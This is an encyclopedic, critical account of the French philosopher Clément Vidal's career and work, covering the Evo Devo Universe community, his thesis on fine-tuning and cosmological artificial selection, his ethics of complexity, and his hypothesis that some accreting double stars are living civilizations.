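# Clément Vidal: career and work

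## Education, posts in Brussels and the Evo Devo Universe community

Clément Vidal is a French philosopher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), the Dutch-speaking Free University of Brussels. He writes about the origin of the universe, its far future, and the place of life and intelligence in both. Springer published his main book, *The Beginning and the End*, in 2014. He has proposed that some double stars are living things, and he writes on the "global brain", the network of people, software and machines viewed as a single intelligence. With John Smart, an American futurist, he founded Evo Devo Universe (EDU), a research community whose members ask whether the universe develops somewhat like an organism.

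Vidal has readers well outside academic philosophy. The press coverage listed on his website includes 2014 pieces in *Le Monde*, the transhumanist *Humanity+ Magazine* and Centauri Dreams, a blog about interstellar flight. His treatment of the end of the universe is probably what draws people interested in the future of intelligence. In about five billion years the Sun will swell into a red giant and make the Earth's surface too hot for life. Moving to other stars would only delay the end of life, since new stars will stop forming once the hydrogen runs out, and eventually even black holes will evaporate. In his doctoral thesis, *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Vidal accepts this physics but questions the assumption that intelligence will always be too weak to affect the outcome, though nobody knows whether it could act on such a scale.

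### Cosmic evolution and the embryo

Cosmic evolution is the history of the universe told as one sequence, from particles and stars to life, minds, societies and technology. Vidal's short version begins with a Big Bang about 13.7 billion years ago. The universe expanded and cooled, atoms formed, and stars gathered into galaxies. On Earth, molecules organised themselves into a first cell. Plants helped to make an atmosphere, more complex organisms competed and cooperated, and cities and machines eventually appeared. The word "evolution" is used loosely here, because in the usual account each kind of order follows and builds on the one before it, without stars breeding or competing.

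Vidal uses the astronomer Carl Sagan's calendar, which compresses the history of the universe into a single year. One second stands for 475 years, and the first humans appear at about 10:30 p.m. on December 31. Vidal grants that humans are tiny in space and late in time, but he thinks complexity is a better measure of their significance, and by that measure humans and their technology rank near the top.

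That reply requires a measure of complexity. The most common one in this literature comes from the Harvard astrophysicist Eric Chaisson, who divides the energy flowing through a system each second by the system's mass. The figures that Evo Devo Universe quotes from him, converted to watts per kilogram, are about 0.0002 for stars, 0.09 for plants, 2 for animals, 10 for brains and 50 for human society. A plant therefore uses about 450 times as much energy per gram as a star. The order looks right, but the community concedes that explosions and jet engines also score very high, and an explosion is not an advanced form of organisation. Chaisson's measure correlates with complexity in the cases people care about, but does not define it.

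To address whether the sequence had to go the way it did, Vidal and Smart divide change into two kinds, with names taken from biology. They use "evolution" for unpredictable change that produces new variety, which is narrower than what biologists usually mean by the word, and "development" for change that goes through predictable stages.

An embryo's development is predictable in outline but not in detail. The fertilised egg of a given species passes through the same stages in the same order, so anyone who has watched earlier embryos can say what comes next. The small events along the way can't be predicted like this. Identical twins start with the same genes and develop the same body plan on much the same timetable, yet they can be told apart. The EDU hypothesis is that universes also develop this way. Two universes that began with the same physical constants would differ in detail, but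 both would produce galaxies, stars and rocky planets at around the same age. If life and intelligence are part of the predictable outline, they are not an accident and should be common. The Earth may be the only place that has them if they are among the details that vary.

It is hard to test whether the universe develops as an organism does. Biologists recognise development by watching many life cycles, by comparing lineages that arrived separately at the same form, and occasionally by computer simulation. There is only one universe to observe, and its history is unfinished. Separate lineages on Earth show at most what tends to happen on planets like Earth. That leaves simulation, which Vidal has made a research programme of his own. A deeper difficulty with the analogy is that an embryo develops reliably because selection acted on a very long line of ancestors, and the universe would need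 ancestors too if it acquired a developmental programme in the same way. EDU's members therefore take a strong interest in the physicist Lee Smolin's hypothesis that universes reproduce through black holes, though no one has observed a parent universe. The community describes its general picture of evolution and development in all adaptive systems as a majority view among its members, "neither exclusive or proven".

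### Studies in Paris

Most of the information on record about Vidal's career comes from pages that he or his institutions wrote. These pages are fairly consistent, but they are not independent sources.

Vidal traces his question to a book he bought in high school, a French translation of *The Mind of God* by the physicist Paul Davies. He says he could not follow most of it, but he remembered the ideas that our universe might give rise to "baby universes" and that mind might be more than a cosmic accident. He began to suspect that the two were connected. In his thesis he calls this a vague intuition, says he does not trust intuitions as such, and tries to turn this one into an argument.

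According to *Clément Vidal*, the biography on the site of his research centre, CLEA, he earned a bachelor's in philosophy in 2002, a master's in philosophy in 2003 and a master's in logic in 2004, all at the University Paris I Panthéon-Sorbonne. It dates his master's in cognitive sciences, from a joint programme of the École des Hautes Études en Sciences Sociales, the École Normale Supérieure and two Paris universities, to 2005. Vidal told the futurist David Houle that he *started* that degree in 2005, so one of the dates may be a year out. He received a teaching diploma from the Université Libre de Bruxelles, the VUB's French-speaking counterpart, in 2009 and a doctorate from the VUB in 2013. He defended his doctoral thesis on 27 May 2013 under the subtitle "Cosmological Speculation and the Meaning of Life", using the word "speculation" to warn the reader.

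The early writings Vidal lists in *Publications* are closer to his later interests than his degree titles suggest. His 2003 philosophy thesis dealt with Georg Cantor, the mathematician who proved that some infinities are larger than others. His 2005 cognitive science thesis critically examined the analogy between the brain and the Internet, an early form of the global brain idea. He told Houle (2023), in *Interview with Clement Vidal / Part 2*, that as a student he had looked forward to learning about artificial neural networks but then found them useful only for rather narrow tasks. In 2007 he published a French translation of "The Logic of Paradox", the philosopher Graham Priest's 1979 paper on a logic that lets some statements be both true and false. A 2005 working paper, drafted for a doctoral project in Lyon, dealt with "open commentary", the practice of printing an article together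 with its critics' remarks. He did the doctorate in Brussels instead, but he kept the idea and used it a few years later.

### Heylighen and the Brussels groups

Vidal's academic home is the Center Leo Apostel (CLEA), a research centre at the VUB. The Belgian philosopher Leo Apostel prompted its founding in 1995, the last year of his life. He thought that knowledge was splitting into specialisms, and he wanted a place where the sciences and humanities could be joined into a coherent worldview, meaning a set of answers to the questions of where things come from, where they are going and what is good. In 2024, according to CLEA's *Latest events*, the university merged CLEA with the Centre for Logic and Philosophy of Science under the name CLEA. Karen François became general director of the merged centre, and Francis Heylighen, who had led the old CLEA and supervised Vidal's doctorate, became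 research director.

Heylighen also directs the Evolution, Complexity and Cognition group (ECCO), which he describes in *Francis Heylighen* as a research group associated with the centre. The Global Brain Institute had a narrower subject, the global brain. Vidal, Heylighen and three colleagues co-wrote one of its working papers, a first specification for a mathematical model of the global brain. Vidal thanks those three colleagues and the ECCO group in his thesis. In practice, the three bodies overlap in membership, and Heylighen is central to each.

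Heylighen taught Vidal about evolution, cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines, animals and organisations) and the sciences of complexity. Vidal already had three master's degrees and had thought his intellectual equipment was more or less complete. He describes what followed as an "intellectual rebirth", and says he was almost angry to have met such simple and powerful ideas so late. He is also grateful that Heylighen trusted him with cosmological questions even though he had no formal background in theoretical physics. In his work on astrophysics, he mostly uses general tools, above all systems theory and thermodynamics, and has relied on specialists to answer his questions about the stars.

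The two men's first substantial joint publication was about "Getting Things Done", a method for organising one's work that the productivity consultant David Allen set out in a 2001 bestseller. The user collects everything that needs attention in an in-basket, then goes through the items one at a time and decides whether each requires action. The user throws away items that require no action, files them for reference or puts them on a "someday/maybe" list. If an action takes less than two minutes, the user does it at once. The user delegates longer actions, schedules them in a calendar or adds them to a list of next actions, and reviews the lists every week to keep them accurate.

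In *Getting Things Done* (2008), Heylighen and Vidal tried to explain why this should work. They argue that the brain is good at recognising things but bad at holding them in mind. Working memory has room for about seven items, and people often fail to recall a fact that they would recognise immediately. Paper and hard disks have the opposite strengths, so writing everything down relieves the brain of the work it does worst. Heylighen and Vidal compare a well-worded list to "stigmergy", the biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé's 1959 term for the way termites coordinate their building by responding to traces that others have left. The note "Call Peter about the new contract" prompts action in a similar way, whereas "contract" would only prompt more thinking. Because new information keeps upsetting plans, they also favour quick correction over detailed planning. They expect a steady run of small,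 completed tasks to bring a worker nearer to "flow", the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's name for pleasurable absorption in a task that matches one's skill.

They acknowledged that no empirical study had yet confirmed the method's claims. A test would be hard to design, they added, since the method sets no explicit priorities against which to measure success. They also admitted that they had not themselves reached a Zen-like calm in the face of administrative hassles. Their argument makes it plausible that external lists reduce strain, but it gives much less reason to think that Allen's system works better than any other well-kept set of lists. The paper includes the idea that minds grow by moving their functions out into the world, which Vidal later applied to the whole planet. He also credits Allen's method with giving him the courage to organise a conference.

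### Evo Devo Universe

The Evo Devo Universe (EDU) community held the conference. In *The Evolution and Development of the Universe*, Vidal (2009) recalls that he and Smart came into contact in 2007 and found they shared the complaint that the scholars who studied the cosmos were mostly theoretical physicists, whose work did not connect with life, intelligence or technology. Biology and complexity science had useful ideas, but these were scattered. Smart's background suited the project, as he had studied systems thinking under James Grier Miller, a pioneer of living systems theory, according to the short biography in AbeBooks' *John Smart*. A secondary account, web3.lu's *Evo Devo Universe*, dates the start of the project to January 2008, which fits Vidal's recollection that he and Smart began work on the website that year.

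They soon decided that people needed to meet in person because a website was not enough. The Complex Systems Institute in Paris paid for a conference, which had early support from the neurobiologist Alain Prochiantz, the cosmologist Jean-Pierre Luminet and Heylighen. The invitation, which the blog Colliding Universes (2008) passed on that July, was addressed to cosmologists, biologists, complexity theorists and philosophers interested in "quasi-organic models of the universe". The conference took place at the École Normale Supérieure on 8 and 9 October 2008.

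Vidal edited the proceedings and used open commentary to do it. After the meeting he sent all but one of the papers to referees and received about forty reports. The exception was a paper by the mathematician Louis Crane, which had circulated as a preprint since 1994 and which other researchers already cited in that form. Vidal then invited public criticism and printed it with the authors' replies. The volume has twelve main papers, twelve commentaries and eight replies. Some of the criticism is severe. Gerard Jagers op Akkerhuis offered a definition of life, and the ecologist Rob Hengeveld answered that definitions of life are unnecessary and can do harm. Vidal also printed objections to his own paper from the physicist Jan Greben and the philosopher Rüdiger Vaas.

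Vidal gave the best-paper award to Laurent Nottale, whose theory of "scale relativity" extends Einstein's relativity to changes of scale by treating space-time as a fractal. In replying to his commentators, Nottale moved his forecast for the complete melting of the Arctic ice from 2011 to 2014 or 2015. The ice did not melt completely in 2014 or 2015. One bad forecast does not refute a theory of space-time, but a more cautious society would probably have given the prize to another paper.

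By the time of the thesis, EDU had a third co-director, Georgi Georgiev, who studies self-organisation through the principle of least action, the physical rule that determines the paths of moving bodies. He was also an editor of the community's most recent book, *Evolution, Development and Complexity* (2019). EDU's discussion list now has about 120 scholars. To join, they must have published at least one substantial article on a relevant subject, which can be a web article if the moderators think it good enough. At least half of the members must have a university or other institutional affiliation. The community's themes include physics, biology, learning, society, artificial intelligence and "accelerationology", the members' term for the study of why complexity seems to have grown faster and faster on Earth. Since 2017 the community has met mainly at satellite sessions of the annual Conference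 on Complex Systems, which was held in Siena in 2025.

EDU openly invites unorthodox ideas but keeps its discussions private, so that established scholars can try out opinions they would not yet defend in print. Outsiders therefore cannot see how hard members challenge one another, though the exchanges of 2008 remain some of the better public evidence that they do. The community has received modest outside attention. *New Scientist* published an article about it in January 2012 by Michael Chorost, whom Vidal's thesis lists among EDU's endorsers.

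### Posts since 2007

Vidal had belonged to CLEA for almost six years when he defended his doctorate. The Flemish research portal's page *Clement Vidal* (researchportal.be) dates his earliest membership from 1 July 2007. That entry runs to September 2021 and overlaps with others. Three begin and end between 2016 and 2021, and another starts on 1 January 2018 and has no end date. The entries may correspond to separate projects or contracts, but the portal lists his role in each only as "member".

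Sources differ on his exact title. ReligionLink, a directory of experts for journalists, calls him "a researcher and an assistant professor". On his home page, Vidal says only that he is a researcher at the VUB, and in 2023 he described himself to Houle as a researcher associated with CLEA. The portal also lists him as a "researcher". This is the safer description, since neither he nor his centre uses the professorial title.

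In 2022 and 2023 Vidal was a visiting researcher at the Berkeley SETI Research Center, where astronomers search for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. He has also written on that subject with Jacob Haqq-Misra of the Blue Marble Space Institute of Science, an American research nonprofit. He is a public speaker and a member of Human Energy, an organisation that promotes the idea of a planetary layer of thought. CLEA, in Brussels, scheduled a seminar by him for 9 October 2026 on what stops the planet's societies from cooperating.

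## The thesis and book: the origin, future and purpose of the universe

Vidal's thesis and the Springer book based on it make a single argument that starts from the question of why the universe suits life, moves on to the idea that intelligence might one day make new universes, and ends with a claim about what is good. Most of the steps go well beyond the evidence, as Vidal knows, so before making the argument, he asks how a philosopher may speculate.

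### Rules for speculation

In *The Beginning and the End*, Vidal divides speculations into three kinds. A speculation is scientific if there are strong reasons to expect that future observations or experiments will support or refute it. It is philosophical if it extends scientific knowledge and philosophical principles to answer a fundamental problem, and fictional if it goes further. The label can change with time. When Giordano Bruno proposed that other stars have planets, nobody knew whether an instrument could ever test the idea, so Vidal counts it as philosophical. Better telescopes made it scientific, and in 1992 astronomers reported the first planets outside the solar system. Bruno also believed that a substance called aether fills the universe, an idea physicists have since dropped.

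When no observation can test a speculation, Vidal asks instead whether it belongs to a good worldview. He offers nine criteria for comparing worldviews. The objective criteria are freedom from contradiction, compatibility with science, and breadth of scope. The subjective criteria are whether a worldview fits people's experience, helps them live well, and moves them emotionally. The social criteria are whether it reduces conflict, encourages people to act for the common good, and comes in the form of stories.

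Vidal tests the criteria on intelligent design, the claim that some features of living things are too complex to have evolved, and on the Flying Spaghetti Monster, a deity that Bobby Henderson invented in 2005 to mock the teaching of intelligent design in Kansas schools. Both address the origin of the world, but intelligent design has wider scope because it is linked to old religions with extensive guidance on how to live, while Henderson's religion was only a few years old and had little. The two do equally badly on compatibility with science, so Vidal concludes, partly in fun, that intelligent design belongs to the "better" worldview.

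That result shows the limits of the method. The criteria cover usefulness and appeal as well as truth, and Vidal lets each philosopher decide how to weight them. Two people can use them to find out why they disagree, but not to settle which of them is right. Scope needs particular care, because any story that covers both the beginning and the end of the universe will score well on it, and Vidal later uses scope to defend his own story.

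### Free parameters and fine-tuning

Free parameters are numbers that physicists have to measure and put into a theory because the theory does not predict them. For example, physicists can measure that a proton is about 1,836 times as heavy as an electron, but they cannot derive the figure from first principles. The standard models of particle physics and cosmology together need 31 free parameters. Vidal (2010), in *Computational and Biological Analogies for Understanding Fine-Tuned Parameters in Physics*, follows the physicist Michael Duff in holding that only pure numbers, such as the ratio of two masses, matter here. The speed of light has a different value in miles per second than in kilometres per second, so a "change" in it may be only a change of units.

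Fine-tuning is the further claim that some of these numbers must lie in narrow ranges for complexity or life to arise. The density of the universe is a standard example. If it had been much higher, the universe would have collapsed long before an ordinary star could burn out, and if it had been much lower, matter would have spread too thinly to form galaxies. Many people infer that a universe with life was very improbable, and conclude that a designer made it or that ours is one of a vast number of universes with different constants.

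Vidal objects to the first inference. Any given bridge hand has a probability of about one in 600 billion, but that alone is no reason to suspect the dealer of cheating. It is also unclear what probability means for a universe when we can observe only one. He draws on the philosophers Mark Colyvan, Jay Garfield and Graham Priest (the logician whose paper on paradox he had translated). If a constant could take any value on an infinite line, and every value were equally likely, the chance of its falling within any finite range would be zero. The chance would still be zero for a range a million times wider than the one life needs, so a probability of zero does not show that the range is narrow.

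Most fine-tuning arguments also change only one parameter at a time. Vidal (2012), in *Artificial Cosmogenesis*, shows how little of the parameter space this explores. Two parameters that can each take three values give nine combinations, which form a square grid. Changing one parameter at a time from the centre reaches five of them and never the corners. The method stays within the circle that fits inside the square, and this circle covers about 78 per cent of the square's area. The equivalent share is 52 per cent with three parameters, about 0.03 per cent with twelve, and 4.56 × 10⁻¹⁵, or roughly one part in 200 trillion, with 31. Vidal notes that even this overstates the share explored. The arguments therefore ignore almost all of the space, though this is no reason to think that the ignored part contains life.

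He therefore calls fine-tuning a conjecture, in the mathematical sense of a claim that people have strong reasons to believe but have not proved. Proving it would require showing that, after a change in one parameter, no adjustment of the others could make life as likely as before. Vidal had earlier been more confident. When the physicist Jan Greben wrote that the existence of fine-tuning was an open question, Vidal replied that it does exist, as a feature of current models. By the time of the thesis, he had distinguished the need to fill in a number from the claim that the number is finely tuned, and he admitted that one of his earlier papers contained a fine-tuning fallacy. This change improved his position and brought it closer to Greben's.

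### The Cosmic Evolution Equation

To make the conjecture testable, Vidal borrows from the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. The astronomer Frank Drake had estimated the number of communicating civilizations in our galaxy by multiplying a string of factors. The cosmologists George Ellis, Ulrich Kirchner and William Stoeger extended the idea to a whole universe, and Vidal calls his version the Cosmic Evolution Equation:

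$$N_{life} = (N_g \times N_S) \times (f_S \times f_p \times n_e) \times (f_l \times f_i)$$

Here $N_{life}$ is the number of planets with intelligent life in a given universe, and the other terms are:

- $N_g$, the number of galaxies
- $N_S$, the average number of stars in a galaxy
- $f_S$, the fraction of stars suitable for life
- $f_p$, the fraction of those stars that have planets
- $n_e$, the average number of habitable planets around each such star
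- $f_l$, the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins
- $f_i$, the fraction of those on which intelligence appears

Astronomers can estimate the first two terms, and the discovery of planets around other stars is improving estimates of the next three. The last two are almost unknown. The equation also assumes that the factors are independent and that life starts on planets, which fits poorly with chapter 9 of the thesis, where Vidal suggests that some double stars are living civilizations.

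The equation can be used to test what Vidal calls robustness, and to test fine-tuning. To test robustness, a researcher could simulate our universe many times with the same constants, changing only chance events such as quantum fluctuations or meteorite impacts. If nearly every run produced galaxies but very few produced intelligence, galaxies would be a predictable part of this universe's development and intelligence would be an accident. To test fine-tuning, the researcher would have to change the constants too, several at a time, and see how common complex universes are among all the possible ones. Vidal calls this work artificial cosmogenesis, after artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in computers. If complexity turned up across a wide range of constants, that would count against the conjecture.

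Some early results point that way. The physicist Victor Stenger simulated 100 universes by choosing four constants at random, each from a range of ten powers of ten. In most of them, stars lived long enough to make heavy elements. Roni Harnik, Graham Kribs and Gilad Perez modelled a universe without the weak nuclear force, one of the four basic forces, and found that it could still have stars and supernovae. However, neither study shows that such universes would have planets, let alone life.

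The main difficulty, which faster computers would not remove, is deciding which universes count as possible and how much weight to give each one. The physicist Jean-Philippe Uzan has pointed out that our universe looks more finely tuned the larger the space of possibilities. Simulations can show what follows from a choice of range and weighting, but they cannot determine that choice. Artificial cosmogenesis could therefore undermine bad arguments for fine-tuning fairly soon, but it would have much more trouble establishing that the universe is fine-tuned.

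### Natural and artificial selection of universes

If the constants do need explaining, the physicist Lee Smolin has tried to do so without a designer, much as Darwin explained the fit between organisms and their surroundings. In Smolin's theory of cosmological natural selection, the matter that collapses into a black hole rebounds and starts a new universe, whose constants differ slightly and at random from its parent's. Universes with more black holes have more offspring, so after many generations most universes should have constants close to those that produce the most black holes. Life is a by-product of this process. Black holes form from massive stars, and carbon monoxide helps to cool the gas clouds in which stars form, so a universe that makes many black holes may well contain carbon too.

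The theory predicts that most changes to our constants would reduce the number of black holes or leave it the same. Vaas (2009), in *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything*, wrote that the prediction still held. He also noted that if it failed, someone could still defend the theory by saying that our universe is not typical. Nobody knows whether black holes produce universes or whether constants change in the process. Smolin's universes do not compete for anything, so the comparison with Darwin is loose.

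Vidal objects instead that intelligence has no part in Smolin's theory. In cosmological artificial selection (CAS), intelligent life takes over part of the reproduction of universes. Vidal named the idea but credits it to earlier authors, including the mathematician Louis Crane and James Gardner, who wrote the first book about it. He compares it to animal breeding, in which a breeder can favour some traits over others without understanding everything that happens in an embryo. A very advanced civilization might likewise use simulations to learn which constants lead to complexity, and then make a real universe with them, perhaps using a black hole.

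The scenario is meant to explain why the physical constants suit life and to give intelligence a way to respond to the heat death of the universe, the state in which no usable energy remains. The constants would suit life because an earlier civilization chose them. In the weakest of Vidal's versions, civilizations make universes only in the future, and our own may have begun in any way. A stronger version adds that somebody made ours. The strongest adds an endless cycle of universes with no first member.

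### Vaas's objections

Vaas first doubts that there is any fine-tuning to explain. Life might adapt to very different conditions, changes to several constants might cancel out, or a deeper theory might show that the constants could not have been otherwise. Vidal replied, as he did to Greben, that current models do need fine-tuning. But he later judged fine-tuning to be a conjecture, which concedes most of Vaas's point. The objection stands, and it weakens the case for CAS because an elaborate solution has little appeal if the problem may not exist.

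Even granting that the constants are fine-tuned, Vaas asks who created the creators. They must have evolved in a universe whose constants already allowed life, and those constants would need explaining too. Vidal replies that every theory of origins faces a similar question, whether it begins with God, a multiverse or a final law of physics. That reply is fair if the question is why anything exists, but Vaas is asking a narrower question about the life-friendly constants that CAS was supposed to explain.

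Vidal's other answer is a cycle of universes with no beginning. He argues that an infinite regress need not be vicious, and that if there was no first universe, nobody has to explain its constants. To avoid pushing the puzzle back to earlier universes, he also assumes that the tuning does not improve from one universe to the next, and he grants that this conflicts with what we know of cosmic evolution. The assumption considerably weakens his explanation, because natural selection explains good design by the accumulation of small improvements, and his cycle has no such accumulation. Each universe suits life because the one before it did. In chapter 4 of *The Beginning and the End*, Vidal warns that people thinking about origins drift towards either a starting point or a cycle because both are familiar from daily life. He still finds cycles the more promising of the two, but his warning applies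 to his own scenario.

Vaas adds that CAS explains a complicated thing by something more complicated, and brings in an intention that nobody can specify. Vidal accepts that Smolin's theory is better if the only question is about the constants, but prefers CAS because it also deals with the meaning of intelligence and its survival. This again appeals to the criterion of scope, which does not help much, since an answer to three questions is no more likely to be true than an answer to one. Vaas says that fine-tuning is a matter of explanation, meaning is a matter of evaluation, and survival is a matter of action, and he doubts that success in one would strengthen the others. He does accept one argument for CAS, which is that if our descendants could make universes, it would be odd if they were the first to do it. However, it is very uncertain whether they will be able to.

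Finally, Vaas asks whether CAS could save life from cosmic doom. A simulated universe would stop when the computer stopped, and Vidal agrees that it would be no refuge. Vaas also cites the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman, who calculated that, because the expansion of the universe is speeding up, any civilization can reach only a finite amount of energy and so can process only about 10¹²⁰ bits of information. Computing power could therefore not keep doubling every two years or so for more than about 600 years. This limit matters to Vidal because he relies on the rapid growth of computing to make his simulations possible.

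Making a real universe looks harder still. Some physicists have speculated that about ten kilograms of matter, squeezed to an enormous density, might form a bubble that expands into a space of its own. From outside it would look like a microscopic black hole that soon evaporates, and the link with the parent universe would close. Its makers probably could not enter it. Even a message sent into it would stretch so much that the new inhabitants would live in a corner of a single letter. Wormholes might offer a way through, but they require negative energy, perhaps more than quantum physics allows.

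Vidal answers that the aim is to rescue cosmic evolution as a whole, rather than the memory of one civilization. This avoids the travel problem, but it is a much smaller promise, because everyone in the old universe still dies. He says that physically producing universes is probably orders of magnitude harder than simulating them, "but not impossible", though no one has yet shown that it is possible. Vaas suspects that it is either too difficult or happens naturally so often that engineers would make no difference. The travel objection holds for any particular civilization, but whether life of some kind could continue is an open question.

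### What the universe is for

Even if CAS were true, it would not give human life a purpose. Vaas points out that our universe could be an accident in somebody's experiment, or a form of entertainment. Vidal needs a separate argument about what is good, which he makes in chapter 10 of *The Beginning and the End*, where he looks for values that would hold always and everywhere.

He draws them from three sciences. Vidal takes from thermodynamics the contrast between a trend towards disorder and a trend towards complexity, and hopes to build a meaning of life in harmony with the second. He takes a series of trade-offs from evolution, such as competition versus cooperation, stability versus adaptability, and exploring new options versus exploiting known ones. He takes values for people and societies as they mature from development. After surveying five kinds of immortality, from the spiritual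 to the cosmological, he concludes that the ultimate good is "the infinite continuation of the evolutionary process".

The usual objection is that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. Philosophers often call the attempt the naturalistic fallacy, and Vidal titles his discussion of it "The Fallacious Naturalistic Fallacy". In the first part of the thesis, he tests whether a person's description of the world is consistent with that person's values. This is sensible, since someone who believes both that everything is determined and that humans are free needs to explain how both can be true. But a great many values would pass the test. For example, a person could, without contradiction, accept the whole history of growing complexity and care only about reducing suffering.

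The trade-offs illustrate the gap between fact and value. We can learn from biology that an animal that never looks for new food will starve when the old supply runs out. To conclude that the animal should explore, we must also assume that its survival is good, and biology does not establish that. A better argument for Vidal's conclusion might be that every other good depends on someone being around to enjoy it. This would make continuation very important as a means, but it would not count against an endless process full of misery. The step from fact to value does not work as a proof, though it may still appeal to people who already care about complexity.

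Vidal later addressed this point more directly in "Universal Ethics", a chapter he wrote with the French computer scientist Jean-Paul Delahaye for EDU's 2019 book. They propose that organized complexity has value in itself, and that we should preserve it, increase it and promote its further growth. To measure it, they use the physicist Charles Bennett's "logical depth", which is roughly the time that the shortest computer program that produces an object takes to run. The length of that program would measure quantity of information rather than organization, since it is greatest for random strings of characters. A string that repeats "ab" has a short program that finishes at once. A random string has a long program, but it also finishes quickly because it only prints the string. A table of the planets' positions over the next century is deeper, since a short program could produce it only after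 a lot of calculation. Living things, books and works of art are likewise the products of long histories.

This avoids the doubtful inference by making the value of complexity a starting point, but it also makes that starting point easier to question. No general procedure can find the shortest program for an object, so people would have to estimate its logical depth. A deadly virus also has a long evolutionary history, and logical depth does not measure the pain it causes.

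## The hypothesis that some double stars are alive

Making a universe, if it is possible, would take a civilization far more powerful than ours. In chapter 9 of *The Beginning and the End*, Vidal suggests that astronomers may already have observed very advanced civilizations and mistaken them for ordinary double stars. He now calls them stellivores, meaning living systems or civilizations that feed on a companion star.

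About half of the stars in our galaxy belong to binaries, pairs of stars that orbit each other. In some close pairs, one member is the dense remnant of a dead star. The remnant can be a white dwarf, which has roughly the mass of the Sun in a ball about the size of the Earth; a neutron star, which is about 20 kilometres across; or a black hole, which is denser still. Its gravity pulls gas off the companion star, a process called accretion. The gas heats up and shines as it falls, and sometimes part of it burns or escapes in an outburst. In Vidal's interpretation, the remnant is the living thing, the companion is its food, and the outbursts get rid of its waste.

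### Why an advanced civilization might be dense

The hypothesis begins with two ways of ranking civilizations. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked them by energy use. A Type I civilization uses about as much power as its planet receives from its star, Type II uses the output of a whole star, and Type III that of a galaxy. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, a review of possible signs of technology beyond Earth, give the scale as a formula:

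$$K = 2 + \frac{1}{10}\log_{10}\frac{P}{L_\odot}$$

Here $P$ is the civilization's power use and $L_\odot$ is the Sun's power output. Humanity used about 19.6 trillion watts in 2021, which gives $K \approx 0.67$. If energy use keeps growing as it has since 1975, we will reach Type I around the year 2500.

The cosmologist John Barrow ranked civilizations by the smallest things they can control. His scale runs from objects of human size down through genes, molecules, atoms, atomic nuclei and elementary particles to space and time themselves. Humans have reached roughly the scale of nanotechnology. Vidal expects civilizations to use more energy as they learn to control smaller things, since manipulating very small things takes a lot of energy, as particle accelerators show. A civilization far advanced in both would use the energy of stars and organise matter at enormous density, so he looks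 for it in white dwarfs, neutron stars and black holes, with the densest as the most advanced.

The last step is the weakest, because fine control does not imply a dense controller. Human engineers can already make parts a few nanometres wide. Vidal has other reasons for his choice, chiefly that dense matter could in principle do an immense amount of computing and that compact remnants outlast ordinary stars. These are reasons why a civilization might want to live there, assuming that life there is possible.

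The better-known proposal for a Type II civilization is the Dyson sphere, which the physicist Freeman Dyson described in 1960. It is a swarm of collectors that would capture a star's light and give off waste heat, which astronomers have looked for with infrared telescopes. One search of five million sources found seven small stars with more infrared light than expected, though dust could explain it. A stellivore would take the star's matter instead of its light, which can yield more energy. A kilogram of gas falling onto a neutron star releases roughly 14 times as much energy as a kilogram of hydrogen does by fusion, but gas falling onto a white dwarf releases only about a thirtieth as much energy as fusion would.

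Searchers for Dyson spheres need to find an unusual object, but the candidate stellivores are already in astronomical catalogues. The difficulty is showing that ordinary physics does not explain them.

### Which binaries qualify

Only a minority of binaries could be feeding, those in which matter flows from one star to the other. The astronomer Zdeněk Kopal called such pairs semi-detached when he divided binaries into three classes in 1955. The stars of a detached pair are too far apart to exchange matter. Those of a contact pair touch, and Vidal expects them to merge.

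Vidal and Kadian (2026), in *Power Density as a Universal Biosignature*, add two conditions. The system must eject some matter beyond its gravitational reach, as an organism gets rid of waste, and it must accrete intermittently, as an animal eats and stops. The second condition rules out about two thirds of the known accreting neutron stars and black holes, which accrete continuously, but Vidal and Kadian are reluctant to exclude these completely because they may have accreted continuously only for as long as anyone has observed them. This makes the condition less useful, since a system that fails it today might still qualify later.

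Intermittent accretion also has a standard explanation. Gas collects in a disk around the dense star until the disk becomes hot and unstable, and then much of it falls in at once. Vidal and Kadian took their white-dwarf data from a study that tested this model.

### The power density results

Vidal and Luciano Kadian, of the University at Buffalo, wrote their paper for a forthcoming book on life on Earth and beyond. They use power density, Chaisson's measure of energy flow per unit of mass, as a possible sign of life that assumes nothing about an organism's chemistry. For an accreting star the calculation is:

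$$\text{power density} = \frac{\eta\,\dot{M}c^2}{M}$$

$\dot{M}$ is the mass that falls onto the dense star each second, $M$ is that star's mass, and $c$ is the speed of light. The efficiency, $\eta$, is the fraction of the falling mass that turns into energy. Vidal and Kadian leave out the companion's mass because they regard the companion as food.

The white dwarf Z Cam has a mass of 1.97 × 10³⁰ kilograms, about the mass of the Sun, and gains 2.40 × 10¹⁴ kilograms of gas per second. If it converts this gas to energy with an efficiency of 0.007, the value for hydrogen fusion, it produces about 1.5 × 10²⁹ watts, or 0.077 watts per kilogram. This is nearly 400 times the Sun's power per kilogram, but only about a twenty-sixth of the human body's.

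| System | Assumed efficiency | Power density (W/kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, seen from space | – | 0.00000003 |
| Sun | – | 0.0002 |
| 130 white dwarfs, energy from accretion | 0.00023 | 0.0048 |
| The same white dwarfs, energy from fusion | 0.007 | 0.144 |
| 30 neutron stars | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| 19 stellar black holes | 0.1 | 0.41 |
| 16 supermassive black holes (control) | 0.057 | 0.48 |
| Human body | – | 2 |

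The white dwarfs appear twice because their score depends heavily on where the energy comes from. If it comes from the fall of the gas, the efficiency is $GM/(c^2R)$, where $G$ is the gravitational constant and $M$ and $R$ are the star's mass and radius. For a typical white dwarf this is 0.00023, about thirty times less than for fusion, which lowers the average score too. Vidal and Kadian prefer the fusion figure, but even the lower average is 24 times the Sun's, so these systems would still score above an ordinary star. The accretion rates are less certain than they look in the table, because astronomers infer them from models rather than measuring them directly.

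For comparison, Vidal and Kadian computed the same quantity for objects they do not consider candidates. Young stars, which accrete gas as they form, scored clearly below both the binaries and life on Earth, so accretion alone does not guarantee a high score. But the supermassive black holes at the centres of galaxies scored as high as the candidates. If Vidal and Kadian had assumed the same efficiency of 0.1 that they used for the smaller black holes, the average for supermassive black holes would have been about 0.84, twice that of the candidates.

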